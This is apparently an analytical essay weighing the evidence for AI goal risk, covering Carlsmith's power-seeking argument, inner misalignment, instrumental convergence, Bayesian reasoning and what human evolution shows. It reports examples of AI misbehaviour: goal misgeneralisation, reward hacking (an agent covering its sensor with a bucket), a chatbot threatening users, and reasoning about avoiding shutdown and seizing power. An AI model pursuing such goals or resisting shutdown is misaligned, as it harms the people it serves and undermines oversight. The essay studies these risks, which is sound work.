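# Evidence and precaution in the case for AI goal risk: what the evolution of human intelligence can and cannot show

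## The claim about AI goals, and what counts as evidence for it

Goal risk is the risk that a capable artificial intelligence (AI) system will pursue goals that would be disastrous for people if achieved. The worry is about as old as electronic computing, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, trace it to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. They also report that experts now disagree widely. Some think human extinction is a plausible outcome, while others expect that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

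People who take the risk seriously give different reasons for doing so. Some conclude from facts about evolution, or about the range of possible goals, that the catastrophe is fairly probable. Others argue that a harm this grave warrants action before anyone has settled how probable it is.

### The chain of premises

The claim usually has four steps. First, very capable AI systems will be agents. Second, some of those agents will have goals that nobody intended. Third, agents with such goals will have reason to seek power, since money, computers and freedom from interference help with almost any goal. Fourth, if they gain enough power, the result could be a catastrophe as severe as human extinction or humanity's permanent loss of control over its future.

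An "agent" here is a system whose behaviour people can explain and predict well by assuming that it chooses actions to bring about some outcome. A chess program is an agent in a limited sense, because the best way to guess its next move is to work out which moves lead towards checkmate. An agent need not be conscious or have feelings.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) sets out the argument in detail for the period up to 2070. It considers systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as scientific research, engineering or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans using a model of the world that represents fairly accurately what power over humans would make possible. Carlsmith's argument has six premises: (1) such systems will become feasible; (2) people will have strong incentives to build them; (3) systems that never seek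 power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to deploy; (4) some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and do great damage (he suggests more than a trillion dollars' worth); (5) this power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power; and (6) that loss would be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He gives each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones hold. A reader can therefore accept that AI agents with the wrong goals will be built and still reject the conclusion, for instance because they expect people to notice and correct them.

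The research group AI Impacts collects the usual reasons for accepting the early links in the argument. Training might produce agents even where nobody set out to build one. Nobody has a full description of what any human wants, or a procedure for giving a powerful system a chosen goal. But AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents* describes the case as suggestive but not watertight, because it depends on how many systems have bad goals, how far those goals are from human ones, and how large the systems' advantage is.

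Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, shows how much the argument depends on these quantities. She places agents on a spectrum from a thermostat to an imaginary system that would build a mining empire to keep one room at 68 degrees. The danger comes from systems towards the far end, but buyers may well prefer something nearer the middle, much as employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who advance the company in ways nobody foresaw. Grace also notes that people's values already differ, so an AI system whose values strayed no further than that might do no worse than some other person in charge. The chain therefore needs more than the easily defended claims that AI systems will have some agency and some error in their goals.

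### Training objectives and goals

The second link, about unintended goals, depends on how developers make AI systems. They make modern systems with gradient descent, which is an optimisation process. Such a process repeatedly changes or selects things so that they score better on some criterion. Natural selection is another example, and so is testing a hundred wing shapes and keeping the one with the least drag.

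A neural network consists of many simple units in layers, with connections between them, and each connection has a numerical strength, its weight. Nobody sets the weights by hand. Training software feeds the network an example, compares the output with the desired output and computes an error. It then works out, for every weight, how the error would change if that weight rose slightly, and moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error:

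new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error

A minimal network has a single weight, which multiplies its input. If the weight is 1, the input is 2 and the right answer is 6, the output is 2 and the squared error is 16. The slope of the error with respect to the weight is −16. With a step size of 0.05, the weight moves from 1 to 1.8, the output rises to 3.6 and the squared error falls to 5.76. Another step reduces the error to about 2.07. Training a large model applies the same procedure to billions of weights, using enormous numbers of examples.

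The training objective is the score that this procedure improves. A language model is first scored on how well it predicts text. In later stages, developers reward outputs that human raters prefer or that a program can verify as correct. The software adjusts the network's weights according to how well its outputs score, without anyone writing a goal into the network. Any set of weights that produces high-scoring outputs satisfies the objective.

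Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, therefore distinguish what a system is *optimised to do* from what, if anything, it *optimises for*. A bottle cap keeps water in because a designer searched for a shape that would, but the cap itself has no goal. Their definition of an optimiser is stricter than the definition of an agent above, because it requires the system to search internally through possible plans or outputs for ones that score well on an objective represented within the system.

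If a trained system has a goal, that goal may differ from the training objective. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that is rewarded for reaching doors in a maze, where every door in training is red. Seeking doors and seeking red things would earn the same reward, so training does not favor either goal. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent might head for either. Once training is over, the training objective no longer affects the agent's actions, which depend only on its weights.

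A difference of this kind between the system's own goal and its training objective is called inner misalignment. When the system competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations, as the red-seeking agent would, researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. Bengio and colleagues describe a real agent that had always found a coin in the same place during training. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. Unintended goals can also come from a badly chosen objective. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes an agent that was rewarded for seeing fewer unwatered tomatoes and learned to put a bucket over its head.

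The training objective is still evidence about a model's goal, though people disagree about how strong that evidence is. Carlsmith's later study, *Scheming AIs* (2023), notes that a model trained by reward does not necessarily have reward as its goal, but also considers it natural to give some priority to the hypothesis that the goal will be close to reward.

### Orthogonality and instrumental convergence

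Two theses from the philosopher Nick Bostrom come up in almost every discussion of the chain. The orthogonality thesis is that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent has for its own sake (Bostrom 2012, *The Superintelligent Will*). Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, so a highly intelligent system could have the single final goal of counting the grains of sand on an island.

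This claim is about what is possible, and it counters the objection that a sufficiently intelligent machine would be bound to become benevolent. It does not establish how likely a real system is to have a bad goal, and Bostrom adds that a combination of intelligence and goals can be logically possible without being easy to build.

The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals would want many of the same means, such as resources and survival. For example, a system can't count sand or cure a disease while it is off, so either goal gives it some reason to avoid being switched off.

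How far this supports the third link is disputed. Thorstad distinguishes three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money helps with nearly everything people want, yet few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they care about other things too. The chain depends on the strongest claim, and Thorstad argues that the leading defences do not establish it. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the idea that power is a convergent means, but doubts that it predicts much unless one knows something about an agent's final goals. He thinks it predicts more for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power.

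### What makes a fact evidence

Probability theory has an exact answer to the question of when a fact supports a claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives it in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after learning the fact = odds before × (probability of the fact if the claim is true ÷ probability of the fact if it is false)

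The quantity in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose someone gives a claim odds of 1 to 4 (a probability of 20%) and then learns a fact that is three times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. The new odds are 3 to 4, a probability of 3/7, or about 43%.

Counting cases gives the same result. If the claim is true in 20 of 100 situations like this one, and the fact turns up in 60% of the true cases and 20% of the false ones (a ratio of 3), then it turns up in 12 true cases and 16 false ones. The claim is therefore true in 12 of the 28 cases where the fact turns up, or 43%. The fact is absent from the other 8 true cases and 64 false ones, so anyone who looks for it and fails to find it should lower their probability for the claim to about 11%.

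Two people who agree on how strong the evidence is can still reach very different probabilities if they started with different odds. Someone who began at 1 to 99 and accepted the same ratio of 3 would end at 3 to 99, or about 3%.

If a fact is equally probable whether or not a claim is true, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the fact doesn't change the odds, however striking it is. In 2023 Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened some users, an episode that *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) treats as a cautionary tale. The threats may be very weak evidence that the chatbot had a lasting goal of harming its users, because a network trained to continue human writing, including quarrels and fiction about rogue machines, could well produce threats without any such goal. The episode is decent evidence for a different claim, that a large company can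 release a chatbot without knowing how it will behave, since such surprises would be rare if developers had firm control.

Reassuring facts should be weighed in the same way. Casper and colleagues note that the space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before the one that destroyed it in 1986. To use invented numbers, suppose each flight carried either a 1 in 25 chance of disaster or practically none. The probability of nine safe flights in a row is about 69% in the first case and nearly 100% in the second. Someone who began by thinking the two cases equally likely should therefore have lowered their probability of the dangerous one only from 50% to about 41%.

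Nobody has measured the frequencies that the formula would need for claims about the goals of future AI systems. The formula is useful mainly as a check on reasoning. Anyone who offers a fact as evidence of a large risk should explain why that fact would be less likely if the risk were small.

The facts need not come from experiments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, the probability of a hypothesis depends on how well it predicts the observations and how plausible it was beforehand, and arguments bear on that plausibility. If an engineer calculates that a bridge design cannot carry its load, we have reason, even before the bridge is built, to expect it to collapse. A theoretical argument about AI goals can also give us reason to expect an outcome, to the extent that its premises are credible. It loses that force if an equally good argument from equally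 credible premises supports the opposite conclusion.

Weak experimental evidence for loss of control does not settle how probable it is. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception and self-preservation, and on that basis judged loss of control "weakly plausible". The phrase describes the strength and direction of the experimental evidence, and they warn against reading it as a probability. The main weakness of the experiments was their artificial settings, which barely affects the theoretical arguments for the risk.

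### A probability or a reason to act

From here on, an "evidence-based argument" means one that supports a probability for the catastrophe with facts that would be less likely if the risk were small. A critic can defeat such an argument by showing that the facts are about as likely either way, or outweigh it with stronger opposing evidence.

A precautionary argument gives a reason to act against a grave harm that has not been ruled out. It does not need a settled probability, although versions of the precautionary principle differ over how much evidence they require. Bengio makes such an argument in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. He argues that the basic case for danger is compelling and the stakes are high, so people should have very strong evidence before they conclude that there is nothing to worry about. Pointing out that the evidence for catastrophe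 is thin does not refute this, because Bengio places the burden of proof on those who offer reassurance. A critic would have to show that the harm is too remote to count or less grave than it looks, that the proposed action would not reduce it, or that the action carries comparable dangers.

In public debate about AI law, people often disagree about what kind of argument they need. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, he called for an approach based on empirical evidence. Casper and colleagues reply that too high a standard of proof leads governments to neglect harms that are new or hard to measure, and that ignorance is a reason to adopt rules that uncover information. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma" because acting early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

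The two kinds of argument often appear together. AI Impacts, for example, judges that each premise of the chain has substantial probability, infers that the probability of catastrophe is too large to neglect, and takes this as a sign that the problem may deserve resources. Undermining the evidence for one premise lowers that probability, perhaps by a lot, but the problem may still deserve resources. Nor does showing that the resources would be well spent make the catastrophe any more likely.

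## What human intelligence shows about whether optimisation can produce agents

Natural selection keeps the variants that leave more descendants. It has no foresight, yet over roughly four billion years it produced people, who form plans and carry them out. This one case, which is very hard to dispute, is enough to show that an optimisation process can produce agents even when nothing in the process aims at them.

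The conclusion is also weak, because it concerns only what is possible. People often confuse it with the claim that producing agents is easy, meaning that a process like natural selection can do it without extraordinary luck, or with the claim that powerful optimisation usually produces agents. A hole in one shows that a golfer can sink a ball from the tee. We would need to know how many shots golfers take to judge whether this is easy, and where the other shots landed to judge whether it is usual.

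Most of the careful work on how easily optimisation can produce agents comes from a debate about a related question, whether engineers could build human-level AI at all.

### The evolutionary argument for human-level AI

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, put the argument in two premises. The first is that evolution produced human-level intelligence. The second is that if evolution could do that, we can produce human-level AI before long, by which he meant within centuries, barring disasters, lack of interest or deliberate prevention. The reasoning behind the second premise is that evolution had no intelligence to guide it, so intelligent people should be able to do it much faster. The roboticist Hans Moravec had earlier compared the situation to flight, which birds, bats and insects showed to be possible long before engineers achieved it.

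Carl Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, treats evolution as setting an upper bound on how hard a problem is. If blind search can solve a problem, it is no harder than that search, and engineers with theories and foresight should usually do better. They have already achieved supersonic flight, which evolution never did. But an upper bound is informative only if it is reasonably low, and Chalmers himself noted that a critic could say evolution needed enormous luck.

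Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, made that worry precise. They distinguish the argument that clever engineers can probably create human-level intelligence because blind evolution did from the argument that engineers could rerun something like evolution on fast computers. Both arguments assume that human intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom argue that its evolution on Earth may be much weaker evidence for this assumption than it seems.

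### Why our own existence may be poor evidence

An observation selection effect is a distortion that arises because some observations are impossible for anyone to make. Everyone who wonders how often intelligence evolves lives on a planet where it did, however hard it is to evolve. Shulman contrasts this with sonar, which bats and dolphins have. If sonar were very hard to evolve, most observers would find none on their planets, so finding it here is evidence that it is not so hard.

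In a simple example, a universe has a million planets with life. On the "easy" hypothesis, intelligent observers evolve on 1 in 10 of them, which makes 100,000 civilisations. On the "hard" hypothesis, they evolve on 1 in 100,000, which makes 10. All civilisations are the same size, and we start by giving each hypothesis a probability of 50%.

Someone who ignored the selection effect would treat Earth as a planet picked at random from those with life. The chance of finding intelligence on such a planet is 10,000 times higher if the easy hypothesis is true, so they would move from even odds to 10,000 to 1 in its favour.

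The self-sampling assumption (SSA) is the rule that observers should reason as if they were a random sample from all the observers in their reference class, the group of possible observers they count themselves among. If that class is evolved intelligent beings, 100% of its members find that intelligence evolved on their planet under both the easy and the hard hypothesis. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the probability of each hypothesis stays at 50%.

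Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), the fact that you exist is also a reason to favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. You apply it by multiplying the odds by the ratio of the numbers of observers in your situation. Here that ratio is 100,000 to 10, so the easy hypothesis has a probability of about 99.99%, which is the same answer the naive reasoner reached.

However, the SIA has two consequences that are hard to accept. On Shulman and Bostrom's hard hypothesis, intelligence evolves on 1 in 10<sup>1000</sup> planets with life. Someone who accepts the SIA would stay confident that intelligence evolves easily even if all the biological evidence favoured this hypothesis by a trillion trillion to one. They would also have to be certain that the world contains infinitely many observers like us, provided they gave the idea any positive probability to begin with. Some philosophers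 accept these results. Anyone who finds them absurd needs evidence about evolution that the selection effect doesn't undermine.

### Octopuses, crows and elephants

One source of such evidence is convergent evolution, in which separate lineages evolve the same trait independently. The selection effect guarantees that observers will find intelligence among their own ancestors and relatives close enough to share it, but not in lineages that evolved it separately, such as octopuses.

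According to Shulman and Bostrom, the last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses later evolved large central nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. The crow lineage split from ours about 300 million years ago, yet an untrained crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. The elephant lineage split from ours about 100 million years ago. These examples count against any hypothesis that places the main difficulty in evolving intelligence between the first nervous systems and animals like these. A more recent review, *Time in mind*, adds the example of cuttlefish, which can recall the conditions under which a cue led to a reward even though their brains have no hippocampus.

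These animals all inherited nervous systems from the same distant ancestor, so comparing them would not reveal an extraordinary piece of luck in that ancestor. There may also be a very hard step between a crow's intelligence and a person's, since only the human line has reached human level. That is weaker evidence of a hard step than it seems, because a species that reaches this level may stop others from following. Humans have taken over the niche of the dominant tool-user and driven many species to extinction.

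Barton and Barrett (2025) argue in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* that psychologists look for human-style capacities in other species and then describe what they find as general intelligence that evolved several times. The experiments often show only that an animal's behaviour is consistent with such a capacity. If a crow's abilities depend closely on its beak, eyes and way of life, they may be weak evidence about how hard it is to evolve a mind like ours. Shulman and Bostrom raised a milder version of this worry when they noted that chess programs beat people at chess, but nobody can extend their methods to most other tasks.

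### The timing of evolution

The timing of human evolution is also evidence. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and will probably stay habitable for a little over a billion more, so humans appeared about four-fifths of the way through that span. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that this counts against the easy hypothesis. The time intelligence typically takes to evolve has no obvious connection to the time a planet stays habitable, so it would be a coincidence if the two were similar. If intelligence typically took much less time, we should expect to find ourselves on a younger planet. The remaining possibility is that it typically takes far longer than any planet stays habitable, and that we are among the rare exceptions.

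The same date also limits the ways in which evolution could have been hard. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) defines a hard step as a necessary random event whose average waiting time is much longer than the time available. The economist Robin Hanson illustrated such steps with a person who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, where we hear only about the successes. In the successful runs, a lock that would normally take 100 hours opens in about the same average time as one that would normally take a million years, some 0.2 or 0.3 hours. Hard steps therefore tend to be spread evenly over the period, with a gap of similar length at the end.

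If every step is hard and the steps must come in order, the probability of completing *n* of them by time *t* is proportional to *t* raised to the power *n*. Among planets where intelligence evolves at all, the share where it does so within the first four-fifths of the available time is therefore 0.8<sup>*n*</sup>. This is 80% for one hard step, 21% for seven, and about 1% for twenty. The date at which we evolved is thus some evidence against a long series of hard steps. Shulman and Bostrom also infer that very probably at most one hard step has occurred since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, about six million years ago.

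But the timing limits only the *number* of hard steps. Steps with odds of one in a thousand and one in a trillion leave nearly the same record on the planets where they happen, so a few hard steps could still make intelligence extremely rare.

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, question whether there were any hard steps. They reject Carter's assumption that the pace of evolution is unrelated to the planet's development. If complex life had to wait for conditions such as an oxygen-rich atmosphere, geology could have determined when it evolved, and our late arrival would not be a sign of luck. A step that happened only once also need not be improbable. The first lineage to take it may have crowded out later ones, or other lineages may have taken it and died out without leaving a trace.

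Biologists long believed, for instance, that the direct ancestors of plant chloroplasts entered a host cell only once, more than a billion years ago. Then they found that an amoeba, *Paulinella*, had acquired something similar from a different bacterium 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years earlier, we would probably not know about them. Mills and colleagues present their account as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not a refutation of it, but it still weakens Carter's argument that intelligence is rare.

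Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect does not severely weaken the evolutionary argument. The argument has strong support under the SIA and mixed, perhaps moderate, support under the SSA, where the data remain consistent with intelligence being extremely hard to evolve. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers sympathised with the SIA and accepted the evidence from octopuses, but he thought the doubts were serious enough that the evolutionary argument should be secondary to an argument from the possibility of simulating a brain. That seems about right, since evolution gives some support to the claim that intelligence is easy to produce, but far more to the claim that it is possible.

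### The computation that evolution used

Even if human intelligence was not especially hard to evolve, the search may have been too large to repeat. Shulman and Bostrom estimated its size by counting neurons. About 10<sup>19</sup> insects with 100,000 neurons each give 10<sup>24</sup> neurons, which they multiplied by ten to include other animals. Simulating 10<sup>25</sup> neurons through a billion years of evolution in one year would take between 10<sup>31</sup> and 10<sup>44</sup> operations per second, depending on how much detail the simulation includes. A simple model needing 1,000 operations per second for each neuron gives 10<sup>37</sup>. The fastest supercomputer of the time performed 10<sup>16</sup>, and they judged that another century of growth at the usual pace would not close the gap.

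Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, since much of natural selection acted on traits unrelated to intelligence, such as resistance to parasites. Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether this would save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and they doubted it would be enough.

Developers built systems of broad ability without repeating evolution's search. They trained neural networks by gradient descent, largely on text written by people, which took far less computation than rerunning evolution would have. That outcome fits the argument from the general difficulty of the problem better than it fits the plan to rerun evolution. It also makes that argument less important, because the systems themselves are now direct evidence on whether engineers can build intelligent machines.

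### From intelligence to agency

The argument so far has been about intelligence, but goal risk requires agents. Someone could connect the two by pointing out that they go together in animals. The most intelligent animals also clearly pursue goals, and we know of no animal that reasons well and wants nothing. The essay *The Evolution Argument Sucks* says that in 2015 it seemed very likely that any AI capable of remotely intelligent behaviour would have easily observable goals.

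However, we would see this pattern in animals whether or not intelligence requires agency. Every animal descends from a long line of creatures that found food, escaped predators and reproduced, so natural selection favoured effective action from the start. Agency in a minimal sense is also much older than intelligence. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) gives bacteria and the Venus flytrap as examples of organisms whose internal states and biological objectives organise their behaviour. Intelligence evolved later, in creatures that were already agents. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, which means the pattern is little evidence that intelligence requires agency. For a useful comparison, we would need an intelligent animal whose ancestors never had to keep themselves alive, and we have none.

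Language models, which are first trained to predict text, come closer to that case. They soon became able to hold conversations that seemed as intelligent as most people's, while showing little sign of goals of their own. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 finding that language models in dialogue did not try to accomplish anything on their own or steer the conversation towards an outcome over several turns. This is evidence against the claim that intelligence must come with goals. It is weaker evidence about more capable systems, because a short conversation offers little opportunity to pursue a goal.

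Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, builds on that limitation in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting*. He argues that the models' weakness at long projects and their apparent lack of desires were more or less the same fact. By "wanting" he means only that a system keeps steering back towards some target despite obstacles. A system that can complete a large engineering project has to do this, because the world is full of surprises. On his view, the early chatbots showed few goals because they could not yet carry out long projects.

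Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, replied that the argument uses "want" in two senses. A system that is good at working out how to get X may be equally good at working out how to get Y, in which case people can change what it "wants" by changing the prompt. The usual arguments for goal risk concern goals that are harder to change or test. Another commenter pointed out that a chess program plans many moves ahead but does nothing to stop someone from tipping over the board.

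Soares is right that long tasks require persistence, and models have since become better at long tasks and more like agents. But this does not settle his dispute with Christiano, because a model may persist only for the duration of the task it has been set. A system could be a very capable agent in that sense without carrying any goal from one task to the next.

A more ordinary reason the models of 2026 work as agents is also that people want them to. Developers connect language models to memory, tools and ways of acting on the world, which the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as extensions. They also train the models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful actions and, according to *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025), arguably makes models better at pursuing goals coherently. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and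 colleagues (2025) describe the leading companies as increasingly focused on building general-purpose agents. They think developers could instead build a highly capable system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals, but their paper is a research plan and does not demonstrate such a system.

The spread of AI agents therefore strongly supports Carlsmith's premise that people will have incentives to build them, but it supports much more weakly the idea that optimisation produces agents even when nobody is trying to build them.

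Even a model with an assigned goal may pursue it half-heartedly. Everitt and colleagues measure goal-directedness by asking how much of its ability a model actually uses:

goal-directedness = (actual score − score from random actions) ÷ (best score its abilities allow − score from random actions)

If random actions would score 5 on a task and full use of a model's abilities would score 10, a model that scores 8 gets (8 − 5)/(10 − 5), or 0.6. In the spring of 2025, researchers tested eight models on tasks such as measuring the heights of a few blocks imprecisely, then building the tallest possible tower from two of them. Most models fell short of 1, often because they took too few measurements, and encouraging prompts helped only somewhat. Those models are now old, but the result shows that a model can have a skill without making determined use of it.

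Identifying a system's goal is harder still. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that no established method exists for attributing goals to such systems. The researchers told a model to reach a location in a grid, then searched its internal activity for signs of a plan. They found a rough map of the model's position and the target, and the model's moves mostly fitted that map. This is decent evidence that the model was pursuing a goal in some meaningful sense, but the researchers had given it that goal.

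Whether optimisation usually produces agents depends heavily on what counts as an agent. If bacteria count, natural selection produces almost nothing else. If an agent must plan over years using a detailed model of the world, as the systems in Carlsmith's argument do, then agents are a tiny minority of what evolution has made. Shulman and Bostrom cite estimates of more than 10<sup>30</sup> bacteria and similar single-celled organisms alive today, against fewer than 10<sup>10</sup> people. We can't infer from these counts how often training produces agents, because every organism counted had to survive and reproduce, and a neural network does not.

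Evolution gives us some reason to expect optimisation to produce agents when it rewards getting things done in a changeable world. Developers now train models on tasks of that kind, and, as expected, those models act more like agents than a system trained only to predict text. We can observe this directly in the models, so the evidence from animals adds little. The human case might add more on whether an agent produced by optimisation will want what the process selected for.

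## The argument from humans not pursuing genetic fitness

Natural selection favoured traits that spread from one generation to the next, but few people make spreading their own traits the purpose of their lives. Several writers on AI risk take this as a sign that training will also produce agents with goals other than the one it rewards. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Natural selection optimised humans for inclusive genetic fitness.
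2. Humans do not aim at inclusive genetic fitness.
3. AI training resembles natural selection in the relevant way.
4. So a trained AI system will probably not aim at its training objective.

Inclusive genetic fitness measures how well an organism's heritable traits spread, both through its own offspring and through the extra offspring it helps its relatives have. A child carries half of its mother's genes, and a niece carries, on average, a quarter of her aunt's. A woman who has one fewer child but enables her sister to raise three more increases her inclusive fitness, because three quarters is more than a half.

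The conclusion is a prediction of inner misalignment, which would lead to disaster only if the later links in Carlsmith's chain also held. How closely training resembles selection is a large, separate question. People dispute the first two premises, though both look like plain facts of biology.

### Two uses of the argument

Hubinger and colleagues use human evolution to explain inner misalignment. Most organisms, such as plants, only carry out routines that selection has favoured. Humans also search for ways to reach their goals, so they do things without evolutionary precedent, such as building computers. Hardly anyone aims to make their own gene variants more common, so people can do very badly by the standard of fitness, for example by deciding not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues put little weight on the comparison, which they call "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent,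 an existence proof. They rest their case on other arguments.

In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, use this argument to support a much stronger claim. They argue that companies could train an AI system to be helpful and honest and still end up with one that has strange goals and no use for people. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, notes that the book relies heavily on natural selection to make this point.

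The book's best-known example is ice cream. Aliens who studied human evolution closely could learn that our ancestors needed energy and salt, and predict that people would crave food that is fatty, sweet and salty. Bear fat with honey and salt flakes fits that description at least as well as ice cream does, yet supermarkets sell ice cream. Similarly, someone who knew every detail of an AI system's training might not foresee what it would do if it had the power to choose.

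Yudkowsky had earlier used ice cream to make a different point in *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*. Ice cream has more sugar, fat and salt than anything our ancestors ate, and extra calories now do harm in rich countries, but our taste buds have not changed. Someone whose deliberate goal was to spread their genes would not eat a cookie unless they were starving. This version directly supports the second premise because it is about a taste that persists after it has stopped being useful, while the version with the aliens is about how hard it is to predict a taste in detail.

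A blogger tested the prediction in *And it was surprisingly good* by serving bear fat with honey and salt to fellow writers. The six who filled in a survey gave the dish an average of 8.5 out of 10, the same average they gave ice cream. They were volunteers who had stayed to the end of a novelty tasting, so the result is weak evidence of what the public would like. Yudkowsky replied that the dish is not a popular supermarket treat. But bears are hard to farm, and a commenter argued that aliens who knew about domestic animals could have predicted cream and plant sugar. Another commenter answered that such explanations are much easier to find afterwards.

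The aliens would at least have predicted the general kind of food correctly. If AI training is about that predictable, developers could foresee roughly what a system will want but get the details wrong, and the danger would depend on how much harm those errors do.

### Whether selection optimised humans for fitness

Suppose a light-coloured moth leaves three surviving offspring on average and a dark one leaves four. If they start equally common, dark moths will make up 88% of the population after seven generations. Critics of the first premise say that selection here is for darkness, and that the fitness values of 3 and 4 only measure how strong that selection is. The trait being selected for can also change. When soot blackened English cities, dark moths were harder for birds to see and became common, and when the air cleared, light moths outnumbered dark ones again.

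On this view, selection never optimised people for one thing called fitness. At various times it favoured desires for sex and for children, a liking for sweet food, and many other traits that people still have. Someone who chooses a career over a third child is weighing one evolved desire against another, as people always have.

Defenders of the argument reply that the shorthand is harmless. If a breeder chooses light moths because he likes the colour, their high fitness is a result of his choice. In the wild, soot changed which colour helped a moth to survive and reproduce, and the population's colour followed. Survival and reproduction explain the change in both directions, so we can reasonably say that selection favours them. Similarly, when a program learns the board game Go against ever stronger opponents, a tactic that used to win starts to lose, though the criterion is still winning.

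The defenders' argument seems to me the stronger one, and biologists use much the same shorthand. Levin and Grafen (2019) write in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design* that most researchers who study why organisms look designed have agreed for decades that selection leads organisms to act *as if* they were maximising inclusive fitness. A plant can act this way without having any aims, so the claim is about how well an organism's traits serve its fitness and leaves open what the organism wants.

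Levin and Grafen accept that the principle is hard to establish in a fully general mathematical model, but think that social biology would be more or less impossible without it. Paternotte (2020) reports wider doubts about whether we should expect selection to maximise anything at all. *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* explains that the popular way of calculating inclusive fitness is also wrong, because it counts a child born thanks to a relative's help towards the fitness of both the parent and the helper. This overstates the benefit of helping, and selection does not always favour genes that increase the inflated total.

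These are reasons to treat the first premise as an approximation, but they don't defeat the argument, because few people aim at the corrected version of inclusive fitness either.

### What counts as a gene

The word "gene" can mean whatever passes a trait from parent to child (a unit of heredity) or a particular stretch of DNA. In *A lot of people want kids*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a person's cells with other molecular machinery. It prevents every illness, lengthens life and leaves the personality unchanged. They expect most parents would eventually be delighted for their children to have it, and conclude that people care about children and families but hardly at all about genes.

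*The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects that this confuses the two meanings. If selection favoured copies of the molecule, animals could easily gain fitness by packing every cell with spare copies of their DNA. They don't do this, and human red blood cells even discard the nucleus that holds it. Selection favours the spread of traits, whatever carries them. If the treated children could pass on their parents' traits by some other means, parents who welcomed the treatment would give up nothing that selection had favoured.

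This is a good objection to the thought experiment, but it does not show that people aim at fitness. As a commenter on the essay pointed out, most people do not treat copying their traits as an end in itself either, and they care about many other things.

The thought experiment also raises a difficulty for both sides. Until now, traits and DNA have spread together, so the history of life is equally consistent with selection for either one. A treatment that separated them would succeed by one standard and fail completely by the other. Hubinger's maze of red doors has the same structure. Before we can say that an agent has departed from its training in a new situation, we have to decide which of the criteria that fit the old situations was the real one.

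### Measuring success by numbers

Jacob Cannell accepts that people do not consciously calculate their fitness, but denies that this matters. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, he argues that an optimiser should be judged by its score, and estimates that humans have scored more than 10,000 times as high as a typical species of great ape. He says the result would be wonderful if AI systems served human goals as well as human brains have served human genes.

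Cannell adds that a species could have become so intelligent that it lost interest in breeding. If this were common, we might expect to find the ruins of such species' cities, but we know of none. He recognises that an observation selection effect makes our own survival weak evidence, but that effect would not stop us from finding the ruins of other species.

However, we have found no ruins from other intelligent species that kept reproducing, either. The simplest explanation is that no other species on Earth became intelligent enough to leave ruins. If so, we know of no failures because there were no other trials. A comment on Cannell's essay lists similar possibilities: the failure may be rare, intelligence may be rare, or the first intelligent species may soon make biological evolution irrelevant. The absence of ruins does little to show which is correct.

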